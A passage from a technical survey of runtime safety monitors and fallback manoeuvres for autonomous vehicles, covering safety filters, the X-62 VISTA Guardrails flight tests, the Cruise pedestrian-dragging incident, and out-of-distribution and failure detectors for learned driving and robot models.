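A simpler example in the same work shows the cause. The filter has to keep the variable *x*₁ from becoming negative. A third variable, *x*₃, grows by itself, and the only way to bring it back down is to make *x*₁ negative for a while. The original controller does this, and the system settles. With the filter, *x*₁ stays at or above zero, but *x*₃ grows without bound. Choi and colleagues conclude that the designer must not use the filter in such a case.

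They derive conditions that prevent the problem and show two remedies in simulation, each on a different version of the cart. The first, a control law designed to stabilize both the cart and the pole, worked only when the filter allowed a fast approach to the boundary. The second added a constraint on the cart's position and speed to the filter, and a motor at the pole's joint to give the filter a second command to adjust. The analysis assumes that actuators have no limits, so a real vehicle might be unable to satisfy both constraints. The original filter had no constraint on the cart, just as a rule was missing in Tsai and Hariri's driving tests.

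Filters cause another problem for controllers that keep learning during operation. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a small aircraft whose learned component corrects for differences between the aircraft and a reference model. When the filter changes a command to protect the aircraft, the aircraft departs from the reference. The learned component corrects for this departure as if it were an error, counteracting the filter more and more strongly until its adjustable parameters reach their upper limit. This can make the aircraft less stable. The remedy is to feed the filter's change into the reference model as well, so that the learned component does not compensate for it.

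### Blending two commands

Blending avoids the optimization problem altogether. The vehicle carries out a weighted average of the proposed command *u*ₚ and the backup controller's command *u*_b:

*u* = (1 − *λ*)*u*ₚ + *λu*_b, with *λ* = e^(−*β* max(0, *h*_I)).

Here *h*_I is the smallest margin that the simulated backup manoeuvre would leave, including the margin by which it ends in the backup set. The constant *β* sets how close to the boundary the backup controller gains influence. With *β* = 1, the backup controller's share *λ* is 5% at a margin of 3, 37% at a margin of 1 and 100% at zero.

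Blending two safe commands can produce an unsafe one, but in this design the backup controller's share of the command rises as the resulting unsafe motion shrinks the margin. To leave the implicit safe set, the vehicle would have to pass through *h*_I = 0, where the backup controller has full control and keeps it inside. The proof requires an exact model and a backup command that varies smoothly with the state.

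Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, tested blending on a human-piloted quadrotor. The backup controller slowed the drone to a hover. Near the boundary, it also moved the drone back inside, because the pilot could otherwise get stuck at the boundary with no control. They also divided the margin by the drone's speed towards the boundary, so that the backup gained influence earlier when the drone approached quickly.

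In one test, the pilot flew the drone toward a virtual wall at up to 104 km/h. The drone began to brake 15 m from the wall and stopped 1.7 m short of it while the pilot was still pushing forward. In another, the pilot sent no commands once the drone was at a height of 70 m, as if the radio had failed. The drone reached 60 km/h as it fell, then stopped 1.8 m above the ground. The team plotted four more flights, in which the drone met a boundary two to four times each without crossing it, and the pilot never lost control completely. The filter took about 0.35 ms per cycle on a 10-gram microcontroller. Filters based on backup barrier functions or predictive control could not have run in real time on the same hardware.

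The evidence is mixed on whether blended filters behave smoothly at the boundary. In the drone team's pendulum simulation, an optimization-based filter began to oscillate near the boundary when they tuned it for a fast approach, but the blended filter did not. Van Wijk and colleagues found the opposite in the vehicle-and-wall example and for an aircraft flying along a geofence, a virtual boundary in the air. The blended filter kept both vehicles safe, but the aircraft's roll angle swung back and forth as control passed between the two controllers.

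Van Wijk and colleagues therefore replace the fixed formula for *λ* with the smallest *λ* that satisfies the constraints of the backup barrier function. This value can be computed in closed form, so the filter needs no optimization software, and it integrates 24 equations for the aircraft instead of 72. The oscillations disappeared in both simulations. However, the filter can choose only among mixtures of the two commands, whereas full optimization considers every command the actuators can carry out.

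### The VISTA flights

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues flew a blended filter called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified to test new flight software. To their knowledge, it was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. Earlier work was limited to simulation. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) simulated an optimization-based filter designed to avoid other aircraft and a geofence at the same time.

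Guardrails predicts the aircraft's motion with eight state variables: roll, pitch and heading angles, north and east position, altitude, roll rate and load factor. Load factor is the acceleration that presses the pilot into the seat, in multiples of gravity (g), and is 1 in straight and level flight. The filter controls the commands for roll rate and load factor. The model treats the aircraft as a point that always flies exactly where its nose points, and assumes that roll rate and load factor follow their commands with a simple lag. It leaves out wind and changes in airspeed, which Guardrails does not control.

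The backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn, and the backup set contains the states in which the aircraft has completed it. A level turn keeps the aircraft between its altitude limits while it turns away from the geofence. In a turn with a bank angle *φ* at airspeed *V*, the load factor and the radius are

*N* = 1/cos *φ* and *R* = *V*²/(*g* tan *φ*).

At 200 m/s and a bank of 45°, for example, an aircraft has a load factor of 1.4 and a turn radius of about 4.1 km, so it has to start turning more than 4 km before a geofence it approaches head-on. Guardrails turns left or right, whichever is shorter. Where both are equally long, the backup command can jump between left and right, which does not fit the proof's assumption that the command varies smoothly.

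The filter combines the altitude and geofence limits by using whichever margin is smallest. It handles the load limits separately, by keeping the commanded load factor between 0.2 and 4 g. This is enough in the model because the load factor follows its command with a simple lag and so never overshoots it.

Singletary and colleagues flew 14 test points in five flights with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. They told the pilots to attack the limits, alone and in combination:

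- **Load.** The pilot pulled hard on the stick and requested far more than 4 g. The command stayed within its limits, but the measured load factor overshot them by fractions of a g.
- **Altitude.** The floor was at 18,700 ft (5,700 m) and the ceiling at 22,700 ft (6,920 m). The pilot tried to push through the ceiling and then the floor. The aircraft stayed between them, and the pilot always kept some control.
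- **Geofence.** The pilot flew straight at the geofence, and Guardrails banked the aircraft until it flew parallel to it. For about 25 seconds the pilot then commanded hard rolls towards the geofence, with almost no effect because *λ* was close to 1.
- **Geofence and floor.** The pilot approached both at once in a shallow dive. Guardrails banked the aircraft to about 60° and pulled up at 1 to 3 g. The test ended when the pilot took over manually.
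- **All three kinds of limit.** In one test the pilot turned hard at the geofence a second time, at a bank of 75°, while descending to the floor. Guardrails let the aircraft pull up but held the commanded load factor to 4 g. In another, the pilot attacked the limits repeatedly for ten minutes.

The aircraft never crossed an altitude limit or the geofence in the tests they describe. They report success on all 14 test points, including some where the measured load factor exceeded its limit. They attribute the overshoot to the simplified actuator model and suggest either adding a margin to the command or using a better model with a proper safe set for the load factor. Exceeding 4 g by a few tenths would be unlikely to endanger an F-16 pilot, but it would violate a requirement that the load factor never exceed 4 g.

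The tests also showed weaknesses in comfort and efficiency. When the pilot kept pushing against the floor, the aircraft bobbed as *λ* rose and fell. A steeper rise in *λ* would reduce this, but the team kept the gentler one to leave the pilot more control. Guardrails also intervened further from the floor than necessary. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and the filter could not respond because airspeed was not among the eight variables, much as the filter for the pole did not respond to the drifting cart. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and on the angle between the nose and the airflow.

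The safety proof applies to the simplified model, not to the aircraft. Singletary and colleagues cite earlier work in which filters built on even simpler models protected drones and walking robots, and the flights add to that evidence. However, the model omits wind, so the calculation does not limit how far a strong wind towards the geofence could carry the aircraft during its turn, which takes more than a minute at 200 m/s and a bank of 45°. Setting a margin for this drift would require assuming a limit on the wind.

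Singletary and colleagues present Guardrails as equally suited to AI pilots, but a human flew every test, even though an AI can also fly VISTA. The proof makes almost no assumption about the source of the proposed commands, and a pilot who deliberately tries to exceed the limits is a demanding test. A learned controller might still expose weaknesses that the pilots did not, for instance by changing its commands faster than a human hand can and so triggering actuator behaviour that the model leaves out.

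## What a vehicle falls back to in the air, on land and under water

Guardrails turned the F-16 round at a geofence because the aircraft could not stop in the air. A backup set has to suit the vehicle, and Hobbs and colleagues describe two common kinds. One is for vehicles that can stop in a safe place, such as cars and aircraft that take off vertically. The other is for vehicles that cannot stop and need a safe path they can repeat, such as a loiter circle for a fixed-wing aircraft.

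Sets of either kind can be so thin that a slight disturbance pushes the vehicle out. For example, if a drone's backup set requires a speed of exactly zero, a gust will push the drone out of the set. This is another reason to use a backup controller that steers the vehicle back. Hobbs and colleagues also suggest finding a larger safe region around the set.

### Stopping, circling and drifting

The calculations here use assumed round figures for illustration. The car from the earlier example stops from 15 m/s in 18.75 m and can then stay there with its parking brake on, using no energy. A multirotor can also stop, but it can hover only while its battery lasts.

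A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving forward to stay up, so it can fall back to circling. At 50 m/s and a bank of 45°, the formula used for the F-16 gives a turn radius of about 255 m. The aircraft needs clear air about 510 m across and completes a circle every 32 seconds. It circles relative to the air, so a wind of 10 m/s moves the circle 320 m downwind on each lap unless the autopilot corrects for it. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it has to pull up before it can circle.

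An underwater vehicle moving at 1.5 m/s and slowing at 0.1 m/s² needs 15 seconds and 11.25 m to stop relative to the water. A current of 0.5 m/s carries it another 7.5 m while it slows and 30 m every minute afterwards. To hold position, it has to drive against the current, which uses energy. If it is buoyant, it can instead rise without power and float, although it will still drift.

Energy determines how long each of these fallbacks can last. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, one spacecraft must keep its distance from another without running out of fuel. They make the remaining fuel a state variable that falls whenever the thrusters fire, and require that it never drop below zero. Their backup sets contain fixed positions ahead of or behind the other spacecraft, and elliptical orbits around it. The spacecraft can stay in any of these positions or orbits indefinitely because none requires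 thrust.

Under the same rule, only the landed state qualifies as a backup set for a multirotor, because hovering keeps draining its stored energy. Circling and holding position against a current are also temporary, so when a vehicle starts either one, it must still be able to reach a landing site or recovery point.

### When the usual fallback is dangerous

Stopping protects a car from what is ahead of it, but the vehicles behind may hit it. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, acknowledged in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) that unexpected braking may increase the risk of a rear-end collision. If two cars are travelling at 15 m/s and the driver behind takes 1.5 s to react, the second car covers 22.5 m before it begins to slow. Even if it then brakes as hard as the first car, it will hit it if the gap was shorter than that.

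A railway crossing is a worse place to stop. *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*, an incident registry entry from The Machine Record, describes a car that became stranded on a crossing on 17 November 2026. When the gates came down, the car reversed through the gate arm to clear the tracks. Murga (2026) reported in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* that local transport officials wanted more say over how such vehicles operate. In January, a Waymo taxi had stopped on light-rail tracks in Phoenix as a train approached, and its passenger got out, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1541*.

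There are no reports of a train hitting either car, and neither account attributes the stop to a fallback manoeuvre. But a car that stopped on the tracks as a fallback would be in the same danger. The backup set for a car should therefore specify where the car may stop, and exclude crossings. Ignoring delays, a car at 15 m/s can stop before the tracks if it is at least 18.75 m away. If it is closer, it has to drive across, so the monitor must already have checked that there is room on the far side.

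A drone's usual last resort is to land, but landing on water can destroy it. *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, a paper from TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, describes a light show with 500 drones in Melbourne in July 2023. After a technical fault, as many as 440 of them tried to make an emergency landing in the Yarra River, and almost 350 were lost. Nobody was hurt. Landing in the river rather than on a crowd may have been acceptable if the rule is meant to protect people, but it was a poor choice if the rule is also meant to protect the drones.

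TII suggests using machine learning and the drone's own sensors to find safe landing zones. This could prevent such losses, but it would make the backup manoeuvre depend on a learned component, so engineers would need a separate argument that the chosen zone is safe.

Surfacing has a similar weakness. Vanderbilt University's *BlueROV2 Autonomy* describes software developed in DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme for a small underwater robot. When the robot's reachability monitor predicts a collision, the robot makes an emergency stop and then rises straight to the surface. Surfacing makes the robot easier to recover in open water, but under ice it could be trapped out of reach, and beneath a ship it could hit the hull or a propeller.

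A current also changes where the vehicle comes up. If it rises from a depth of 30 m at an assumed 0.3 m/s, the ascent takes 100 seconds, and a current of 0.5 m/s carries it 50 m sideways. The monitor therefore has to check for ice and ships along the whole path of the drift, not just overhead. Where ice covers the surface, returning to the opening may be the only fallback that allows recovery, so the vehicle has to keep enough energy to get there.

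### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

A fallback manoeuvre can also do harm before the vehicle reaches its final state. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise taxi. Cruise (2024) filed two commissioned investigations with the California Public Utilities Commission: a law firm's review of the company's dealings with regulators, and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent reconstructed what the car did after it hit her:

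| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). Its software registers a side impact. |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 s | The car stops. |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath. |
| 3.8 s | Traction control responds because her body is resisting the car's motion. |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between wheel rotations triggers another stop. |
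| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 ft (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). |

The car pulled over because its software mistook a frontal impact for a side impact. The software chose its response partly from the type of object and the side of the car that was hit. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but for this side impact it chose to stop in the outermost lane. The pedestrian was so low and close that the lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected only her raised leg, so the tracking data placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

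The car was already in the outermost lane but moved anyway because its map had the edge of that lane wrong. Exponent's analysis for Cruise found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so the harm came from components that were working as designed. The collision software treated every object other than a motor vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so the pullover was not caused by a failure to recognise a person either. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

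A general check on the wheels ended the manoeuvre. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that without it the car might have dragged the pedestrian for up to 100 ft (30 m). Koopman also points out that the car was designed to slow gradually, which fits the three seconds it took, although Exponent describes the response as an immediate stop. He advises assuming that both commissioned investigations give the most favourable picture of Cruise, which wanted to regain the trust of regulators and the public.

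Engineers call the state a driverless car falls back to a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman objects that the standard behind the term requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, which need not be the least risky option. Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should not move again until the position of every vulnerable person nearby is unambiguous, including anyone under the car. Waiting briefly for remote staff would help to establish this. Cruise's staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over.

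A car that moves when it should have waited can drag someone, which is far worse than holding up traffic for a few seconds by waiting unnecessarily. Robotaxis had already blocked traffic in highly publicised incidents, and Koopman suggests that the criticism may have influenced Cruise's design. When the Cruise car first stopped, it was already in a state that would normally count as a backup set, and it left that state without good evidence that moving was safe.

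Cruise recalled the collision-detection software on 950 vehicles, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023). With the updated software, the car would have remained stationary in this collision. The update fixes one error that leads to the wrong fallback. A rule that the car stays put after any collision until someone has checked around and under it would also cover unforeseen errors.

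### Ranking several fallbacks

A vehicle with several fallbacks needs a rule for choosing among them. Cruise ranked its fallbacks for malfunctions by how much driving ability the car still had. The scale, which Exponent reproduces in its analysis for Cruise, has five levels:

| Level | Condition | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor fault that causes no hazard | Finish the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, under tighter limits if necessary, then return to base |
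| 3 | Fault that puts the ability to drive at risk | Pull over to a safe place and park |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually and steer out of high-risk areas such as intersections, using a secondary system |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the current lane |

As faults get worse, the fallback requires less of the car but may leave it in a more dangerous place. A car at level 5 stops in its lane even if the lane crosses a railway. This is a reason to pull over at level 3, while the car can still choose where to stop.

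After a collision, Cruise used a different ranking, based on the likely severity of injury. The two rankings can conflict. A car with a level 3 fault should normally pull over, but it should stay still if someone is underneath it. Designers have to decide in advance which ranking takes priority.

The underwater robot's software gives its failsafes priority over the mission. According to Vanderbilt University, they cover conditions including a low battery, a lost pipeline and a geofence. Obstacle avoidance stays active throughout. An immediate threat from an obstacle triggers the emergency stop and ascent, whereas a longer-term risk can lead the robot to skip a waypoint or return home.

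### Keeping a fallback within reach

A ranking of fallbacks helps only if the vehicle can still carry out the one it selects. The decision module can test the fallbacks in order, as it does with several backup controllers, but the test must account for the remaining energy and any loss of actuator strength.

Suppose a multirotor uses 400 W in flight and its landing site is 600 m away. It flies there at 10 m/s and then descends 50 m at 2 m/s. This takes 85 seconds and uses about 9.4 watt-hours. If a headwind halves its speed over the ground, the trip takes 145 seconds and uses about 16.1 watt-hours. The safety margin is

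*h* = energy remaining − energy needed to land − reserve.

The drone has to leave for the landing site before *h* falls below zero. Even hovering reduces the margin, and a stronger headwind can reduce it suddenly. The calculation therefore needs an assumed limit on the wind, as calculations of other safety margins do.

An actuator failure changes what the vehicle can do, so the monitor has to repeat the test with the new limits. Three assumed failures show the effect:

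| Vehicle and manoeuvre | Distance needed normally | Distance needed after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Car stopping from 15 m/s | 18.75 m at 6 m/s² | 37.5 m at 3 m/s² |
| Aircraft circling at 50 m/s | 255 m radius at 45° of bank | 700 m radius at 20° of bank |
| Underwater vehicle stopping from 1.5 m/s | 11.25 m at 0.1 m/s² | 22.5 m at 0.05 m/s² |

Some failures make particular fallbacks impossible. An aircraft without engine power cannot circle at a constant height. If it can glide 10 m forward for every metre it descends, from 500 m it can reach landing sites up to 5 km away in still air, less the distance lost in turning. An underwater vehicle with weakened thrusters may be able to compensate by redistributing thrust among them. But if its top speed through the water falls below the speed of the current, it can neither hold position nor return upstream, so surfacing may be the only option.

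Repeating the test after a failure may be too late. A car travelling at 15 m/s can stop for an obstacle 30 m away if its brakes work fully, but if they lose half their force it needs another 7.5 m. No fallback that relies on those brakes can make up that distance, though the car may still be able to steer round the obstacle. To guarantee that braking alone is enough, the envelope has to assume the weaker brakes before anything fails, which means allowing twice the stopping distance on every trip. The alternative is a second braking system that can deliver the full force if the first fails.

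## Detecting inputs the learned component was not trained for

As the taxiing aircraft showed, a monitor of the vehicle's state offers little protection if it relies on the same wrong estimates as the controller. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, give an example from a simulated emergency-braking system. A network estimates the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and a learned controller uses the estimate to choose the braking force. They trained the network on images with little or no rain, where its average error was about half a metre. In a run with heavier rain, the error grew to almost 11 m and the braking car hit the stopped one.

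If a network overestimates the distance to an obstacle by 11 m, a state monitor that relies on that estimate brakes 11 m too late. A car braking at 6 m/s² would then hit the obstacle at 11.5 m/s (41 km/h).

Engineers therefore add a monitor for the learned component's inputs, internal activity (often called features) or outputs. Many of these monitors check for *out-of-distribution* inputs, which are unlike the component's training data. Such a monitor can raise an alarm while the vehicle is still far from the boundary of its envelope.

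### From a strange image to an alarm

Cai and Koutsoukos use a method called inductive conformal anomaly detection, which works as follows:

1. Engineers divide the data into a training set and a *calibration set*. For the braking system, these contained 8,160 and 2,040 images from the same simulated conditions.
2. They choose a score for how strange an image is. One option is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds images like its training data well and others badly, so the difference between the original and the rebuilt image can serve as the score.
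3. They compute and store the score of every calibration image.
4. On the road, the monitor scores each new image and compares the result with the stored scores. This gives a *p-value*, which is small if few calibration images are as strange as the new one.
5. The monitor combines the p-values of successive images and raises an alarm if too many are small.

If *k* of the *n* calibration scores are at least as large as the new score, the p-value is

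*p* = (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1).

With 999 calibration scores, of which 4 are at least as large as the new one, *p* is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. A monitor that flags every image with a p-value of 0.01 or less would flag this one. Cai and Koutsoukos don't add 1 to the numerator and denominator, so they would get 4/999, which is almost the same. But their formula gives zero when the new score is larger than every calibration score, and the guarantee holds only if the ones are included.

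The guarantee limits the false-alarm rate. If a new image comes from the same conditions as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 scores. It therefore has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten, which is equivalent to a p-value of 0.01 or less. This 1% is an average over possible calibration sets, and a particular set of 999 images will usually give a rate between 0.5% and 1.7%.

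The guarantee holds for any score, even a random number, so it does not ensure that the monitor will detect anything. A monitor that scored inputs at random would flag heavy rain no more often than light rain. Engineers have to measure the detection rate separately, on unfamiliar inputs that they thought to collect.

Koutsoukos tested this kind of detection on airport images from Boeing. The networks were trained on pictures of aircraft and ground vehicles, and pictures of people served as the unfamiliar class. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was about 0.85. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing would give 0.5.

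### 360 false alarms an hour

A camera that delivers ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, it raises 360 false alarms an hour, and no vehicle could brake or hand over control that often. Lowering the threshold reduces false alarms, but the size of the calibration set limits how low the threshold can usefully go. One false alarm an hour would require a threshold of 1/36,000, but with 999 calibration scores the p-value can never fall below 1/1000. The calibration set would need at least 35,999 images.

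Combining several images is more practical, because a single odd image matters less than a run of them. Cai and Koutsoukos multiply together a factor for each p-value:

*M* = product of *κp*^(*κ* − 1), with *κ* between 0 and 1.

If *κ* is 0.5, a p-value of 0.005 multiplies *M* by about 7.1, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.71. Ten images in a row with a p-value of 0.005 bring *M* to about 310 million. If only one of the ten has that p-value and the others have 0.5, *M* is 0.31. Cai and Koutsoukos average *M* over all values of *κ*, so they do not have to choose one.

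For independent images from familiar conditions, *M* averages at most 1, so it reaches 100 in at most 1% of cases. But successive camera images are not independent, because an odd-looking image is usually followed by another. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore chose their alarm thresholds by trial, and the complete detector's false-alarm rate has been measured but is not guaranteed.

In 200 simulated braking runs, the detector raised an alarm in all 92 runs in which the rain exceeded the training range, and in at most 2 of the other 108. The average delay was 0.6 to 1 second, depending on the settings, and a car travelling at 97 km/h covers up to 27 m in that time. One version of the detector took about 2 ms per image. The autoencoder version took 37 ms when it rebuilt each image ten times. When it rebuilt each image twenty times, it took 75 ms, which is longer than the 50 ms between images.

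The test was too short to show that the false alarm rate is as low as it looks. If the runs lasted about seven seconds each, like the one Cai and Koutsoukos plot, the 108 ordinary runs amount to about 13 minutes of driving. Even with no false alarms in that time, the true rate could be as high as 14 an hour.

### Unusual inputs and harmful ones

A detector of unusual inputs can raise alarms for harmless inputs and miss harmful ones that look ordinary. Cai and Koutsoukos also monitored a simulated car that steers directly from camera images, on roads painted with black lines meant to make it crash. Their detector raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69 of them. They leave open how a monitor could tell from the images alone which attacks would cause a crash.

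A monitor can ignore harmless novelty by considering only the parts of an image that affect the learned component's output. Koutsoukos multiplies the autoencoder's error by a saliency map, which marks those parts. An oddly shaped cloud then adds little to the error if the component does not use the sky. Similarly, R2U2 uses a map of sensitive areas on the lens to discount harmless dirt.

A more serious difficulty is that how unusual an input is may be unrelated to whether the learned component fails. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested several monitors on VAD, an end-to-end driving model that turns camera images directly into a planned path for the next three seconds. They counted a plan as a failure if it differed from a human driver's path by more than 2 m on average, or led to a collision that the human's path avoided. Of 5,119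 plans, 31% failed.

| What the monitor used | AUROC for failure |
|---|---|
| Strangeness of the front-camera features | 0.50 |
| Strangeness of the features in the model's overhead view | 0.53 |
| Planning features, with training on known failures | 0.84 |
| The car's motion, route command and planned path, with training on known failures | 0.90 |
| The planning features, motion, command and path together | 0.89 |

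The strangeness scores predicted failure little or no better than guessing. Monitors trained on examples of failure did far better, and the best one needed no access to the model's internal features. In a second task, mapping lanes, the strangeness scores were more useful and reached an AUROC of 0.73. Whether strangeness predicts failure therefore depends on the model and the task, and engineers have to test it for each.

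The AUROC of 0.90 overstates how well the best monitor would prevent accidents. A plan can count as a failure because the car would drive more slowly than the human did, which is often harmless. When Advani and colleagues tested how well the monitor identified plans that would bring the car within 1 m of another road user, the AUROC fell to about 0.70. They also scored the plans against recorded drives, so the plans never affected what happened next.

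There is also evidence that dangerous scenes can be easy to perceive. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) analyses simulated collisions between an end-to-end driving model and other road users. In 95.9% of them, the model had detected the other road user before the collision and then planned badly. The study did not include a novelty detector, but images in which the model can detect the other road user are probably not very different from its training data. A state monitor that predicts collisions independently would be more useful in these cases, so the two kinds of monitor cover different failures.

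### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

An alarm is more informative if engineers know how the problem it reports affects safety. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, starts from a proof that the vehicle is safe as long as certain assumptions hold. While the vehicle operates, each assumption has its own monitor, which estimates the probability that the assumption still holds. A logical formula determines how to combine these estimates into one confidence value for the whole mission.

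Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. The proof rests on these assumptions, among others:

- **A1:** The vehicle is in a state for which the proof succeeded.
- **A2:** It responds to commands as the model predicts, within a known error.
- **A3:** The measured distance to an obstacle is accurate enough.
- **A4:** The measured distance and heading to the pipeline are accurate enough.
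- **A5:** The obstacle detector misses no obstacles.
- **A6:** It reports no obstacles that do not exist.

Some of them matter only part of the time. While the detector reports no obstacle, the distance to an obstacle plays no role and there can be no false report. The condition for safety is therefore

(no obstacle reported ∧ A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A4 ∧ A5) ∨ (obstacle reported ∧ A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A3 ∧ A4 ∧ A6),

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The printed formula has A5 and A6 the other way round, which contradicts the explanation beside it. Requiring all six assumptions at all times would also be safe, but it would lower the confidence for no reason.

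The estimates have to be *calibrated*, so that an assumption holds about 80% of the time when its monitor outputs 0.8. The simplest way to estimate the probability that two assumptions both hold is to multiply their probabilities, so confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. This is exact only if the assumptions are independent. Otherwise, the true value can be anywhere between 0.7 and 0.8. The range can be much wider at lower confidence. For two values of 0.6, the product is 0.36, but the true value can be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6.

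*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on a simplified pipeline mission without obstacles. The vehicle counted as safe if it would stay between 10 and 50 m from the pipeline, the range of its sonar, for the next 30 seconds. It started 12 to 22 m away, heading towards the pipeline, and had to turn sharply. In a third of cases, on average, a fin got stuck and limited the turn. One monitor estimated whether the vehicle was in a state covered by the proof (A1), and the other checked whether the vehicle's last four measurements fitted the model of its motion and sensors.

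The evaluation used 194 simulated runs, with 20 predictions in each. Half of the data was used to calibrate the monitors and half to test them. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the reported confidence and how often the vehicle was safe.

| Monitor | AUROC for safety | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| State only | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Motion and sensor model only | 0.66 | 0.24 |
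| Product of the two | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Logistic regression on the two | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Bayesian combination | 0.92 | 0.14 |

Multiplication hardly improved on the state monitor alone. The Bayesian combination was much better at separating safe from unsafe situations. It updates its confidence with each new pair of readings, but it first needs data showing how the two monitors behave together. Engineers who develop the monitors separately may not have this data.

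For a safety monitor, overconfidence is worse than excessive caution. In its worst range, the product overstated the probability of safety by 0.18 on average. When Ruchkin and colleagues penalised overconfidence more heavily during calibration, the overstatement disappeared, but the average calibration error rose from 0.11 to 0.31. A vehicle using the more cautious version would abandon more missions that were going well.

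In this study, the vehicle stayed safe in only 6% of cases where the assumptions failed, so the assumptions were closely tied to safety. This is partly because every run required an immediate sharp turn. A stuck fin would matter less to a vehicle with plenty of room.

Like Denney and Pai's indicators, these monitors need no separate rule for each fault. A stuck fin, for example, shows up as a departure from the motion model. But the confidence value alone does not identify the fault, and Ruchkin and colleagues note that a vehicle needs to know the cause to respond well. Ruchkin and colleagues' error bounds also cover only two assumptions at a time and rely on a form of independence between them.

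### Learning to predict failure

Some newer robots and cars use vision-language-action models, which produce movements from camera images and an instruction in words. Researchers have developed much of the failure detection for these models on robot arms, where examples of failure are easy to collect.

In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) train a small network on the model's internal features, using complete runs labelled only as successes or failures. The network learns which moments in a failed run signal the failure. A conformal method then uses a separate set of successful runs to set an alarm threshold for each moment. This limits the share of successful runs that have a false alarm, rather than the share of images that do. With a limit of 5% and tasks that take a minute each, a robot would raise at most about three false alarms an hour.

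Their comparison also shows that novelty detectors are less accurate on new tasks. The best of these reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on failures and on successes) of 76% on tasks in its training data, but only 64% on new ones. Another fell from 67% to 51%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. These detectors score a new task as unusual even when the robot performs it correctly.

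The conformal limit also holds only for runs that resemble the calibration runs. *SAFECAST* (2026) addresses this problem for robots whose images or instructions change after deployment. It trains and calibrates the detector on sets of contrasting examples. A stricter limit on false alarms still raises the threshold, so the detector misses more failures.

Choosing a fallback also requires predicting what kind of failure will occur, which is harder. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) reports that the best version of its monitor identified the right kind of failure 39% of the time on familiar simulated tasks and 26% on new ones, compared with 14% for guessing. On a real robot, the same version's accuracy fell from 57% on familiar tasks to 16% on new ones, below the 20% expected from guessing.

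An accurate prediction is also of little use if the response to it makes things worse. *RESCUE* (2026) therefore restores a simulated robot to the moment of an alarm and measures how well different interventions work from there. It recommends judging a monitor together with the intervention it triggers. The usual test, which measures only prediction, would not have shown that the racing cars' gap follower crashed more often with a monitor than without one.

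### Checking a driving model against its own explanation

Some driving models write a short explanation with each planned path, such as "slow down for the red traffic light". In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) use this text as a rule that a monitor can check. They collected 150 explanations and paths from Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from Nvidia, and judged them by hand.

A third of the explanations were unreliable, usually because they described something that was not in the scene, such as a car ahead that was actually in the next lane. Explanations for keeping to the lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, but those for changing lanes, the more difficult manoeuvre, were reliable in only 16 of 42.

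Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match the planned path. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore a warning sign, but even a perfect mismatch detector would flag 19 safe paths along with the 7 unsafe ones, and would miss the other 2 unsafe paths.

Yu and colleagues used language models to compare the text with the path. The F1 score, which is high only if the monitor finds most mismatches and raises few false alarms, was between 0.56 and 0.62 when the models received only coordinates. It rose to between 0.65 and 0.82 when they also received the path's position relative to the lanes, because coordinates alone can make a car following a bend appear to be changing lanes. These scores apply only to explanations that people had already found reliable, and no one would do that screening on the road.

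### Large models as monitors

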